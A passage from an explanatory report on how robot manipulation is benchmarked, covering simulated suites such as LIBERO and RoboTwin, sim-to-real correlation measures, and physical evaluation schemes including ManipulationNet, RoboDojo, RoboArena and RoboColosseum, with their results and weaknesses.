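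Success at practiced tasks carried over poorly to new ones. On HandsOn's 16 transfer tasks, which involve new objects, new combinations of skills or soft materials, no trained policy succeeded in more than 1% of trials. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in three of 160 (1.9%). Evo-DexBench has an easier version, in which policies get 50 demonstrations of each of four related tasks, then eight of a fifth. No policy averaged more than 15% on these fifth tasks. Training on the related tasks did help π0.5, which performed about as well as it did with 16 to 32 demonstrations of the new task alone.

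Moving a skill to a different hand is another form of transfer. Pei found little evidence that policies can do this without further training when the task involves complicated contact and the hands have different shapes. *DexJoCo-X* (2026) provides the same six tasks for seven hands, which makes this transfer easier to study.

Comparing a hand with a gripper is also useful, because the hand may not perform better. *DexSuite* (2026) tests both on some of the same simulated tasks. Policies with a hand matched or beat those with a gripper on several of these tasks, but precise tool use remained difficult. If a gripper already does a job well, a hand's extra joints may not be worth their cost.

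### DexBench

POMDAR's tasks come from studies of human movement, so it isn't obvious which of them matter to a factory. In *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, Ryu, Ahn and Cho (2026) propose DexBench, a benchmark based on customers' needs in manufacturing, logistics and services. All three work for RLWRLD, whose business is robot hands and the models that control them, so they have a commercial interest in which tests buyers adopt. Ryu is the company's founder and chief executive.

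DexBench rates each task on two scales. One describes how difficult the object is to perceive and control, from rigid parts to materials that bend or change. The other sorts the skills needed into five categories: finding a secure grip, placing contact accurately, acting at the right moment, using force to detect a slip or fit a part into place, and dividing a job into steps so the robot can recover from mistakes. Lifting a box off a shelf needs one of these skills, while plugging in an electrical connector needs all five.

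In DexBench, Ryu and colleagues identify 18 basic tasks and combine them into about 80 cases, which they say cover most of the manipulation in those industries. A buyer could check a robot against the tasks on a production line instead of relying on an overall rank. Companies including Lotte and SK Telecom have endorsed the plan. For now, DexBench is useful for describing tasks, but the article contains no scoring rule, no robot results and no data to support the claim about coverage.

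### Measuring touch

Touch should matter most when the fingers hide the object from the cameras. Cheng and colleagues tested this by running KineDex, a policy designed to use touch, with and without its touch data. With touch data, average results were better in five of Evo-DexBench's six groups of tasks, with clear gains in turning knobs and moving hinged parts. However, the version without touch data also wasn't trained on how much force to apply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the touch data. KineDex still ranked below π0.5 overall.

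The simulation gives every policy the same 123 touch points, each measuring the force pressing directly against the hand. Physical sensors vary much more. Pei describes three main types: skins whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, arrays that detect electrical or magnetic changes, and soft pads with a camera inside that films how the surface deforms. One type produces a grid of pressure readings while the camera produces video, and there is no agreed way to convert both into the same description of a contact, so a policy trained on one type may be unable to use data from another.

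Manufacturers often advertise the number of sensors in a hand. Xiaomi's has 1,500 touch points, and PaXini's DexH13 has 1,140. But more sensors don't necessarily make a hand more capable. Pei cites an experiment in which a Shadow Hand kept 93% of its performance after its sensors were cut from 92 to 21. Another common figure is the smallest force a hand can detect, but this doesn't show whether the hand can locate a contact or sense when an object is starting to slip.

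Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* describes how the lack of a standard holds back the adoption of sensors. Potential customers have difficulty comparing or using the sensors' data, so neither they nor the sensor makers make much progress. The COMPARE Ecosystem, a group with funding from the US National Science Foundation, is working on the shared definitions, data formats and test methods that a standard would need. Participants from companies and universities independently identified touch data as a gap.

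### Endurance

A hand can do well in all these tests and still wear out too quickly for paid work. The POMDAR results come from 1,140 attempts over about 25 hours, spread across the four versions of the hand. According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. The ORCA hand has run for 10,000 cycles in a row without a failure, which is good for a research hand but equals only about one day of warehouse work.

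Leading commercial hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. At warehouse rates, that would be one to two months of use. Pei warns against treating such figures as a replacement schedule, because manufacturers don't all use the same loads or the same definition of failure. The load can greatly affect how long a hand lasts. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object.

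## Testing manipulation in simulation

Simulation avoids wear and manual resets, so researchers can run far more trials than on a physical robot. But a policy can get a high score by learning the details of the test.

### What a simulator computes

A simulator stores the position, speed, shape and mass of every object and every part of the robot. In short time steps, it calculates the forces from the motors, gravity and contact between objects, and updates all the positions. It then draws the images that the robot's cameras would see and passes them to the policy. Scoring is automatic because the simulator has the exact position of every object and can check whether, say, the spoon is in the bowl.

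Simulated trials cost little because they need only computer time. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the X2Real benchmark, reports that a simulation step with three cameras took 22 milliseconds on one desktop workstation, down from 47 before the company's engineers made the physics and rendering run at the same time. Laboratories can run many simulations in parallel. They can also reuse a trial's random seed, the number that fixes details such as where the objects start, so that two policies face identical scenes.

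Many of the errors arise from contact between objects. Calculating contact between detailed surfaces is slow, so simulators generally replace each object with simpler shapes, such as boxes, spheres and capsules. Fast-moving objects can pass through each other between two time steps, and X Square Robot runs an extra collision check to make this rarer. Friction values are largely educated guesses. The company's software sorts objects into rough material classes by appearance and type, and applies standard values to each class.

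Soft objects are even harder to simulate because they change shape. The company has tested its fastest simulation mode only on rigid objects, not on cloth or loose particles. Camera images also introduce error, because simulated cameras produce clean pictures unless a developer adds blur and noise, and simple graphics don't reproduce real lighting and textures. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites performance drops of up to 30% when policies move from simulation to physical robots.

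The arm's motion is easier to simulate accurately. X Square Robot replayed recorded movements in its simulator and adjusted two control settings until the simulated arms followed the real ones to within millimeters. The company acknowledges that these settings may still be wrong when the gripper pushes against something.

### Four common benchmarks

In CALVIN, a robot arm at a table gets five instructions in a row, and the run ends at the first failure. The benchmark has 34 tasks, such as opening a drawer or moving a block, and four versions of the table, called A to D. In the hardest standard setting, policies train on A, B and C and are tested on D. The score is the average number of tasks completed per run, over 1,000 runs. Both *FluentAct* (2026) and *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) report policies that reached 4.52 out of 5. An older policy, HULC, averaged 3.07 even though its training included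 D, according to *EquiVLA* (2026).

The policy's success rate falls along the chain, which the average does not show. The policy in *FluentAct* completed the first task in 98.9% of runs but all five in only 80.7%. If it had completed every task as reliably as the first, it would have finished all five in about 95% of runs. The rate probably falls because each later task starts with the arm and the objects wherever the previous task left them.

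LIBERO has 40 tasks for a single arm, in four groups of ten. Three groups focus on where objects are, which object to use and what to do with it, respectively, and the fourth has longer tasks. Each task normally gets 50 trials, for a total of 2,000. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for 19 policies, ranging from 96.9% for π0.5 to 99.4% for the paper's own VLA, also called CogACT2. LIBERO is saturated, meaning that top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. The same two policies are much further apart on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, where CogACT2 scores 26.5% and π0.5 scores 6.9%.

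RoboTwin 2.0 tests two-armed robots in two kinds of scene. Clean scenes resemble the basic demonstrations, while randomized scenes vary features such as clutter, lighting and backgrounds. A policy called CogACT2 averaged a 95.3% success rate across both when it trained on 50 clean and 500 randomized demonstrations per task. When it trained only on the clean ones, it scored 90.4% in clean scenes and 74.0% in randomized scenes. Another policy, Fast-WAM, had a success rate in randomized scenes of 1.9% after clean-only training and 91.8% after training on both kinds. A RoboTwin score therefore means little unless the developer states what data the policy was trained on.

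BEHAVIOR-1K is much broader, covering 1,000 household activities, many of which require a robot to move around a home and complete a long series of steps. The winning entry in its 2025 challenge, which used 50 of the activities, scored about 26%. That score includes partial credit and is a year old, so it isn't comparable with the 2026 success rates above.

### What the high LIBERO scores concealed

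LIBERO's test scenes use the same instructions, objects and goals as its training scenes. Only the starting positions change, by amounts that are hard to see. The training set is also small. *CounterAlign* (2026) counts an average of 6,800 recorded steps per task in LIBERO, compared with 41,800 in CALVIN. Both features make it easier for a policy to succeed by memorizing movements.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LIBERO-PRO* by making larger changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, the gripper closed where the bottle had been. The arm also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. On LIBERO's goal tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, while π0.5 still had a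 success rate of 38%.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 10,030 variants covering seven kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting and the arm's starting pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. After the outer camera moved, a version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the wrist succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% without the wrist camera.

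Rewording the instructions usually lowered success less, partly because some policies made little use of them. The version of OpenVLA with a wrist camera did about as well on LIBERO's object tasks without instructions as with them. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero.

Better training has since fixed many of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained a policy on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate when the camera was moved from 55.6% to 92.8%. CogACT2 now scores 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole. Other recent policies drop further. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a VLA called ABot-M0 scores 96.8% on LIBERO but 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus.

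Changes to the task itself remain harder. CogACT2 scored 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO, the highest in Liang and colleagues' comparison. The team found a similar weakness on RoboTwin when they kept the starting images identical and changed only the instruction. CogACT2 succeeded in 61.2% of these tests, but in only 10.8% of those where the instruction specified the order in which to stack objects.

These changes can also reverse a ranking. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model on LIBERO's tasks by trial and error, without demonstrations. They compared its results with published results for π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every task.

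| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Familiar scene, different task | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Familiar task, objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO average, four kinds of change | 53.3% | 62.1% |

π0.5 leads by 22.5 points on the standard test and trails by 8.8 on LIBERO-PRO. Its LIBERO-PRO average also combines two extremes. For the average to be 53.3%, π0.5 must have scored about 96% on the two changes missing from the table, which reword the instruction and alter the objects' appearance. It was almost perfect when the movement it had learned still worked, and usually failed when it needed a different one. Small differences between papers matter less. Liang and colleagues give π0.5 an average of 58.6%, five points higher.

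### Checking a simulator against physical robots

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus run in simulation, so they can't show how well a policy would do on a physical robot. To find out whether simulated scores predict real ones, researchers run the same policies on matching tasks in both settings and compare the results. SimplerEnv, a 2024 project that recreated existing robot setups in simulation, established this method for current robot policies.

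One way to compare the results is linear correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It equals 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Another is to check whether the simulator puts the policies in the right order. SimplerEnv does this with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For two policies *i* and *j* with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ:

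**violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator reverses their order, otherwise 0**

MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation. It is 0 if the simulator ranks all the policies correctly, and it rises only slightly if two almost equally good policies are in the wrong order.

A simulator can do well on both measures and still give the wrong success rates. The table shows five hypothetical policies.

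| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| C | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| D | 55% | 20% | 35 points |
| E | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

The policies rank in the same order in both settings, so MMRV is 0, and *r* is 0.997. A developer who chose A from the simulated results would have the best policy. But the simulated scores are 34 points too high on average. If people succeed at the real task 85% of the time, A's simulated score would be higher than theirs, even though its real score is 25 points lower.

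If B and C swapped their real results, the correlation would still be 0.94, but the simulator would rank them in the wrong order. The largest violation would be 10 points for B, 10 for C and 0 for the others, giving an MMRV of 4 points.

In its September 2026 test, X Square Robot compared tasks instead of policies. It trained one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, only on data from physical robots, then ran it on eight tasks in simulation and on real robots. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 for progress scores and 0.74 for success rates. On the five simpler tasks, such as putting blocks on matching colors, it was 0.99 and 0.96. The policy did badly in simulation on the other three tasks, which needed more precision. It put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of the real trials but none of the simulated ones.

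The recordings suggest why the precise tasks were different. The real robot put a spoon in a bowl every time. The simulated one succeeded 80% of the time, but it usually needed repeated attempts to pick up the spoon, and in one run it needed ten. A robot can keep trying with a spoon, but when the simulated robot fumbled the glasses, their legs sometimes folded, which left the policy in a situation its training hadn't covered.

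X2Real's correlations are evidence that the simulator can predict which tasks will be difficult for a policy, but not that it can rank several policies. The sample is also small. With eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.74 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.95 by a standard approximation.

Tang and colleagues' results come closer to testing whether simulation ranks models correctly. They ran three versions of their model on the same two tasks in simulation and on a physical two-armed robot. With the tasks weighted as in the real trials, the simulated success rates were about 11%, 32% and 74%. The real rates, from 30 trials per version, were 0%, 23% and 60%. The versions ranked in the same order, but simulation overstated each success rate by 9 to 14 percentage points. However, versions with such different abilities are easy to rank, and the simulated robot was a different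 model of robot from the physical one.

### Choosing versions and finding weaknesses

If a simulator ranks policies reliably, developers can use it to choose which ones to try on a physical robot, even if its success rates are inaccurate. Policies with similar scores still need a physical comparison. A few physical trials can also help correct the simulated scores. X Square Robot describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a small number of matching real ones to estimate the real success rate and its margin of error.

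Simulation also helps researchers find weaknesses, because they can change one feature at a time and record every step. X Square Robot tested its newest policy in 40 trials of carrying fruit to a basket in a familiar setting, and another 40 with different backgrounds and table surfaces. In the familiar setting, the policy picked up the fruit in 39 trials and placed it in the basket in 36. With the different backgrounds and surfaces, it picked up the fruit in 31 trials but placed it in the basket in only three, so most of the added failures came after the robot had picked up the fruit.

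Simulated scores alone can't support a claim of human parity. The scores in this section have no human reference, and a person teleoperating a simulated robot would be working with simulated friction and contact. Simulation can also hide how slow a policy is. On X2Real's tests with unfamiliar conditions, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 36.2%, slightly above the 34.3% of the best trained policy. But it took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, and the simulation paused during that time. One of the tasks involves picking up an object from a moving turntable, which in a physical test would keep turning while the model decided.

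## Testing manipulation on real robots

Tests on physical robots involve real physics, but it is hard to make results comparable between laboratories. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble et al., 2026) describes a conflict between making tests realistic, letting many laboratories take part, and ensuring that results are authentic, meaning that everyone did the same task with the same objects and reported what really happened. Simulation is less realistic. Competitions are realistic and authentic, but only teams that can get to the venue can take part. Standard sets of objects are realistic and widely available, but usually nobody checks how a laboratory used them.

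### Sending the same objects to every laboratory

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the standard-object approach with its assembly task boards. The boards are set up for small manufacturing jobs, such as inserting pegs, fastening threaded parts and routing cables, and come with written test instructions. A laboratory can test any robot on them at any time, but readers of its published success rate or video have to trust that it followed the instructions and didn't leave out failures.

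ManipulationNet uses similar tasks and adds a way to check the results. The organizers send each laboratory a kit of objects, or files for 3D-printing the parts that don't need much precision. The laboratory sets up its own robot and points a separate camera at the workspace. When the laboratory starts the ManipulationNet software, a central server immediately registers the trial. Each team gets a limited number of trials, so it can't make 100 attempts and submit the best one.

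The server then sends a random one-time code, which the team must show to the camera to rule out an old recording. While the robot works, the software reports the robot's progress to the server, and at random moments the server requests a hash of the current video frame. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. After the run, the software sends a hash of the whole video and uploads the video itself. Before scoring the run, judges check that the code is visible, the hashes match and the video agrees with the progress reports.

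These checks make it very hard to submit an edited video. They are weaker evidence of who was controlling the robot, because a hash would look the same if somebody off camera were teleoperating it.

The peg task has a clear scale of difficulty. Robots must insert steel pegs in five shapes, from round to L-shaped, into holes with clearances of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 millimeters. The tightest clearance is less than the width of a typical human hair, and the board is transparent, which makes the holes hard for cameras to see. If the best robots could manage a clearance of 1 millimeter one year and 0.1 millimeters the next, that would be direct evidence that they had become more precise.

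Other tasks make it harder to prepare for one exact layout. In the cable task, the server reveals the route during the test. In the clutter task, the server sends an arrangement of five household objects, and a person places the objects to match a template overlaid on the camera view. The robot then has to remove them one at a time.

The disadvantage is that every laboratory brings its own robot, so a team with a better arm or a good force sensor could beat a team with a better policy. That's fine for a factory choosing a complete system, but it's hard to tell whether an improvement came from hardware or software.

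### Bringing every policy to the same robots

Organizers can avoid that problem by hosting the robots themselves. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) put ten robots of four types online. A developer downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, trains a model on them and requests a test. During the test, the model stays on the developer's computer, fetches camera images from the robot and sends back movements, which the robot carries out in order. Organizers therefore don't have to install unfamiliar software, and companies don't have to hand over their models.

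Even on the same robot, results depend heavily on how a person sets up the objects. Yakefu and colleagues have seen a success rate range from 0% to 100% with the same model, task and objects. To study this, they had three kinds of tester run the same two tasks. People who had collected the training data tried to reproduce its layouts. Newcomers had only the written instructions, and their results were unstable. The models' developers got the best results because after each run they moved the objects toward places where the model tended to succeed, though their placements still looked random.

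RoboChallenge therefore uses image matching, as RoboDojo does in the pen task. The organizers set aside some demonstrations from the training data, and the tester lines up the objects with the first image of one of them. This gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers. However, every model also faces the same starting layouts. A developer could learn to exploit them, although the team hadn't seen this happen.

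A larger weakness is that the organizers can't check what is running on the developer's computer. A developer could claim to use one general model but run a different one for each task, or have a person steer the robot. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this and encourage developers to release their models and code.

RoboChallenge's first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks. In October 2025, π0.5 had the best success rate, 42.7%, and a progress score of 61.8. A run with a small flaw can still count as a success. For example, opening a drawer is worth ten points, and a robot that opens it but doesn't return its arm to the starting position gets nine and succeeds.

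### RoboDojo

RoboDojo also lets developers connect a model remotely, but it has stricter rules for publishing the results. To get a verified place on the leaderboard, a developer must do the following:

- Run the policy through the official system, with three repetitions in simulation and tests on all three types of physical robot.
- Pass a check on hidden layouts. If the success rate differs significantly from the rate on the public layouts, the entry is invalid.
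- Release the exact model tested, its code and settings, and instructions for reproducing the result.
- Allow the organizers to publish the videos.

A nonprofit foundation runs the leaderboard with academic partners and accepts no company sponsorship. Developers can appeal a score they think is wrong. The rules let other researchers rerun the models, which addresses RoboChallenge's main weakness. But a company that keeps its best model private can appear only on a separate, unverified list.

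The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks in five groups. The generalization tasks test whether a policy works in new surroundings. In half of these trials, the background, lighting and objects change, and up to 25 extra objects clutter the table. In one memory task, the policy is shown another arm putting objects in a basket and must repeat the order. The open tasks combine familiar skills in tasks that do not appear in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested 30 policies by July 2026 and had three expert teleoperators do the same simulated tasks with virtual-reality equipment.

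| Skill | Simulated tasks | Best policy's success rate | Teleoperators' success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | 12 | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8 | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open tasks | 8 | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average of the five groups | 42 | 8.8% | 76.0% |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA led overall and was best at memory and long sequences, but X-VLA was best at precision. The gap between policies and people was widest in generalization and the open tasks. Policies did much worse when the scene was changed. For example, π0.5's progress score on the generalization tasks fell from 20.9 in ordinary scenes to 5.8 in altered ones. Simulated scores have since risen, with CogACT2 reaching 26.5%, three times the best average here.

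The 18 physical tasks use three two-armed robots, the ARX X5, Piper and Piper X, with six tasks for each robot and ten trials per task. In the July 2026 results, π0.5 had the best success rate of the ten policies tested, 12.8% (23 of 180 trials). Expert teleoperators using the same robots scored 100% on every task.

π0.5's average also depended heavily on two tasks. Stacking bowls and standing bottles upright accounted for 11 of its 23 successes. On the other 16 tasks, it succeeded 7.5% of the time. No policy completed a single trial of six of the tasks, which included plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and capping the pen.

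The physical ranking differed from the simulated one. InternVLA-A1 came 17th of 30 in simulation but second on the physical robots, with a success rate of 7.2%. The sim-to-real gap could explain some of the difference, but the physical tasks also differed from the simulated ones and may have suited the policy better.

Physical tests also show behavior that a score from simulation can hide. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that its trials needed close monitoring. In simulation, those movements would only have lowered its score, but a physical robot can hit the table or break something.

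### What the teleoperators' perfect scores show

The arms and grippers are good enough for all 18 tasks, not just the pen task, and most of the shortfall is in the software. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate software from sensors, because a person standing beside the robot can look directly at the table, while a policy has only the images from three cameras.

The perfect scores don't mean that the hardware is as capable as human hands. Chen and colleagues needed 100 successful demonstrations of every task for the training data, so the benchmark includes only tasks that the grippers can do. The operators were also unusually skilled. Each had more than 1,500 hours of experience with physical robots and had helped to record the demonstrations.

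The comparison says little about speed, either, because the leaderboard has no time for a person using bare hands.

The overall score is fairly repeatable. When Chen and colleagues ran the full physical test three times for three policies, the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Results for a single task varied much more. For π0.5, the standard deviation was 23 points on storing something in a safe. A rise of several points could therefore be real progress in the 18-task average but could easily be chance on a single task.

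RoboDojo-RC, a variant from robocurve, tests general language models, which the July results don't cover.

### Comparing two policies side by side

Fixed tasks make a test repeatable, but they cover few of the places and jobs a robot might encounter. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead lets evaluators choose their own tasks and compare two policies under the same conditions.

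An evaluator asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without revealing their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs the first policy, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second. They give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, choose the one they prefer and explain why. The server receives the recordings along with the scores.

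Laboratories don't need to reproduce each other's scenes, because each comparison takes place in a single scene. Evaluators can't easily favor a particular policy, since they don't know which one is running. But Atreya and colleagues didn't test whether the system could withstand deliberately false preferences, and some evaluations are incomplete. Letting people choose their own tasks also makes it hard to measure the effect of a single change, such as moving a camera.

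To encourage people to contribute, the organizers give evaluators one credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have their own policy compared at another laboratory. Each laboratory does about as much work as it would testing its own policies on site, but its policies are tested in many more scenes.

### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn pairwise preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy *i* an ability, θᵢ, and calculates the chance that an evaluator will prefer it to policy *j*:

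**P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

If the abilities are equal, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A computer finds the abilities that best explain all the recorded preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model predicts that A will beat C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

The basic model ignores differences between tasks, which is a problem because a very easy or very hard task reveals little about which policy is better. RoboArena's version sorts the comparisons into hidden groups of tasks:

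**P(i beats j) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θᵢ + ψᵢₜ − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θⱼ + ψⱼₜ − τₜ)]**

Here νₜ is the probability that a comparison belongs to group *t*, and τₜ is the group's difficulty. The term ψᵢₜ allows policy *i* to be better or worse at those tasks than its overall ability suggests. The first σ is roughly the chance that policy *i* does well, and the expression in brackets is the chance that policy *j* does not. The first is close to zero on a very hard task, and the second is close to zero on a very easy one. The computer estimates all these values from the preferences alone.

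Atreya and colleagues tested RoboArena with seven policies and 612 comparisons at seven universities. After each comparison, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, bringing the total to 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from all the trials more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The check somewhat favored RoboArena, because those trials used the same tasks and scenes as its comparisons. Still, it is good evidence that a policy's results on a few standard tasks may not predict how it will rank across many everyday ones.

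A ranking can't show how far the policies are from human ability, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between the policies' ability scores. Adding the same number to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Evaluators can also prefer the policy that fails less badly, so the top-ranked policy might complete most tasks or hardly any.

Published scores can be misleading. In June 2026, Spirit v1.6, a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led RoboArena with 1,924 points, ahead of two Nvidia models with 1,881 and 1,763, according to *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026). On the usual Elo scale, a lead of *d* points means a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). If these scores follow that scale, Spirit v1.6 would beat the higher-scoring Nvidia model about 56% of the time and the other about 72%. The scores don't show how far these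 models are from human performance.

Adding a teleoperator to the comparisons would help only once policies started to win some of them. If the person won every time, the best-fitting ability gap would be infinite, so the data would show that the person was better but not by how much. Measuring the gap would then require success rates or completion times on the same tasks.

### RoboColosseum

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines side-by-side comparisons with a separate test on fixed tasks. It has a pool of more than 100 robots in five countries and has used up to 30 hired full-time operators instead of volunteers. The first study ran from September 17 to October 28, 2026, and covered five VLAs and three general language models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

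In the Open Track, evaluators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. The policies had no training on the specific tasks. Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10 and recorded whether each policy succeeded. A statistical model then estimated the policies' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together:

**P(success) = σ(θ − β)**

θ is the policy's ability and β is the task's difficulty. If both policies succeed, the task was probably easier than expected, and if both fail, it was probably harder. A simple preference could be a tie in both cases. The evaluator's rating provides a starting estimate of the difficulty, which the results then adjust.

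Even the highest-ranked systems failed most of the time. The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that evaluators rated from 1 to 4, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing or using tools, and no system had a success rate above 13% in any of them. The general language models were competitive with the VLAs. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the low-cost SO-101 arm and the two-armed YAM robot.

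Getting a stable ranking took many comparisons. After about 1,120, the order agreed with the final ranking on 90% of pairs of systems on average, and reaching 95% took about 4,750. When the team divided the sites at random into two halves, the separate rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and YAM robots, but only 59% for the SO-101. Random orderings would agree on 50%. When the team chose the most informative pairs to compare, the ranking reached about 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000.

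The Fine-tune Track has five fixed tasks for each of four robots. The VLAs train on 100 demonstrations of each task and then get 25 trials. This training often changed how the VLAs ranked against each other. On the Franka arm, for example, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track but first in the Fine-tune Track.

RoboColosseum, RoboChallenge and RoboDojo all tested π0.5 after training it on demonstrations of their tasks, with very different results.

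| Test | Robot | Tasks | π0.5's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboColosseum | Two-armed YAM | 5 | 93.6% |
| RoboColosseum | Franka arm | 5 | 84.0% |
| RoboColosseum | SO-101 arm | 5 | 77.6% |
| RoboChallenge | Four types | 30 | 42.7% |
| RoboDojo | Three two-armed types | 18 | 12.8% |
| RoboColosseum | Unitree G1 humanoid | 5 | 0% |

Two-armed robots scored 13% on RoboDojo in July and 94% on RoboColosseum in October, but these results don't show that robots improved that much in three months. Both results came from the same model family. The tasks were different, and stacking cups or opening a microwave is easier than plugging in a charger. The robots and the details of training also differed.

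The five VLAs did much worse on the humanoid. None completed any of the tasks, which included folding a towel and hanging up keys, although their average progress scores ranged from 13 to 23. Operators had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task on the same type of robot, so the hardware alone can't explain the failures. However, RoboColosseum did not measure how often human operators succeed.

RoboColosseum could also become a useful public record of failures. Its partners plan to publish every attempt, including failed ones, and to provide 10,000 hours of testing, according to O'Shei's *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues say these hours will be free for academic laboratories and partners.

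### BAAI's REAL evaluation

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) introduced its REAL evaluation on November 24, 2026. *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that REAL's physical ranking covers ten models, 50 tasks and 5,000 trials. That works out to ten trials per model on each task, as in RoboDojo, but with nearly three times as many tasks. InternVLA-A1.5 came first with 66.56 points. In a separate ranking based on 98 simulated tasks, π0.5 led with 59.83.

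The scores are reported in points rather than as success rates, and there is no human score for comparison. BAAI announced its own robot models at the same event, so it has an interest in how people measure them. The number of tasks is a strength, but the ranking would be much more useful with results for each task and a human score.

BAAI has also started a competition with tasks from 17 partners in areas such as warehousing, home services and manufacturing. The evaluation will cover safety and the cost of teaching the robot a job, as well as performance.

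### Which tests track dexterity

The table compares the tests as measures of progress. "Transfer" means the test includes objects, places or tasks the policy wasn't trained on.

| Test | Realism | Repeatability | Human reference | Transfer | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST boards | Physical assembly parts | Same objects, but laboratories score themselves | None built in | Depends on the laboratory | Any laboratory and robot |
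| ManipulationNet | Physical parts, including very tight fits | Same objects, with central checks | None built in | New cable routes and object layouts | Any laboratory and robot |
| RoboChallenge | Physical tabletop tasks | Image-matched resets | None | Little | Remote access, but no check on the model |
| RoboDojo, physical tasks | Physical tabletop tasks | Image-matched resets and stable overall scores | Expert teleoperators on the same robots | Little | Verified entries release their model and code |
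| RoboArena | Scenes that evaluators choose | Matched only within each comparison | None | Broad | Outside policies and evaluators welcome |
| RoboColosseum, Open Track | Homes, offices, factories and other sites | Good for two robots, poor for the SO-101 | None | Broad | Plans to publish every attempt |
| RoboColosseum, Fine-tune Track | Physical robots outside the laboratory | Fixed tasks with 25 trials each | None | Little | Demonstrations are public |
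| BAAI REAL | Physical robots | Ten trials per model and task | None reported | Not reported | Public rankings |

RoboDojo's physical test is the most credible of these for tracking how far robots are from human performance. It has fixed tasks, verifiable entries, plenty of room for scores to improve and a human result on the same robots. PhAIL is a useful complement because it measures speed, although its bin-picking task takes less dexterity than most of RoboDojo's tasks.

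RoboColosseum's Open Track is the best evidence of transfer if readers look at success rates for tasks of similar difficulty as well as the ranking. RoboArena is useful for choosing between policies but not for measuring how close they come to human performance. ManipulationNet's peg task could become the clearest measure of precision if enough laboratories submit results from comparable hardware.

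RoboDojo, RoboArena and RoboColosseum all use grippers, so even a perfect score on them would be little evidence of how well a robot can use fingers. POMDAR and the simulated hand benchmarks are more relevant, but POMDAR's published results depend on a human operator, and the simulated benchmarks still need physical tests.

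## Checking whether a robot score can be trusted

Even a well-designed test can produce a misleading score if it has too few trials or if the developer chooses which ones to report. A reader can audit a claimed result by first calculating which success rates fit the reported number of successes and trials. The reader can then check how the trials were divided among tasks, whether competing policies faced the same conditions, and whether the developer could have selected the attempts, helped the robot or trained it on the test scene.

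### How many trials a claim needs

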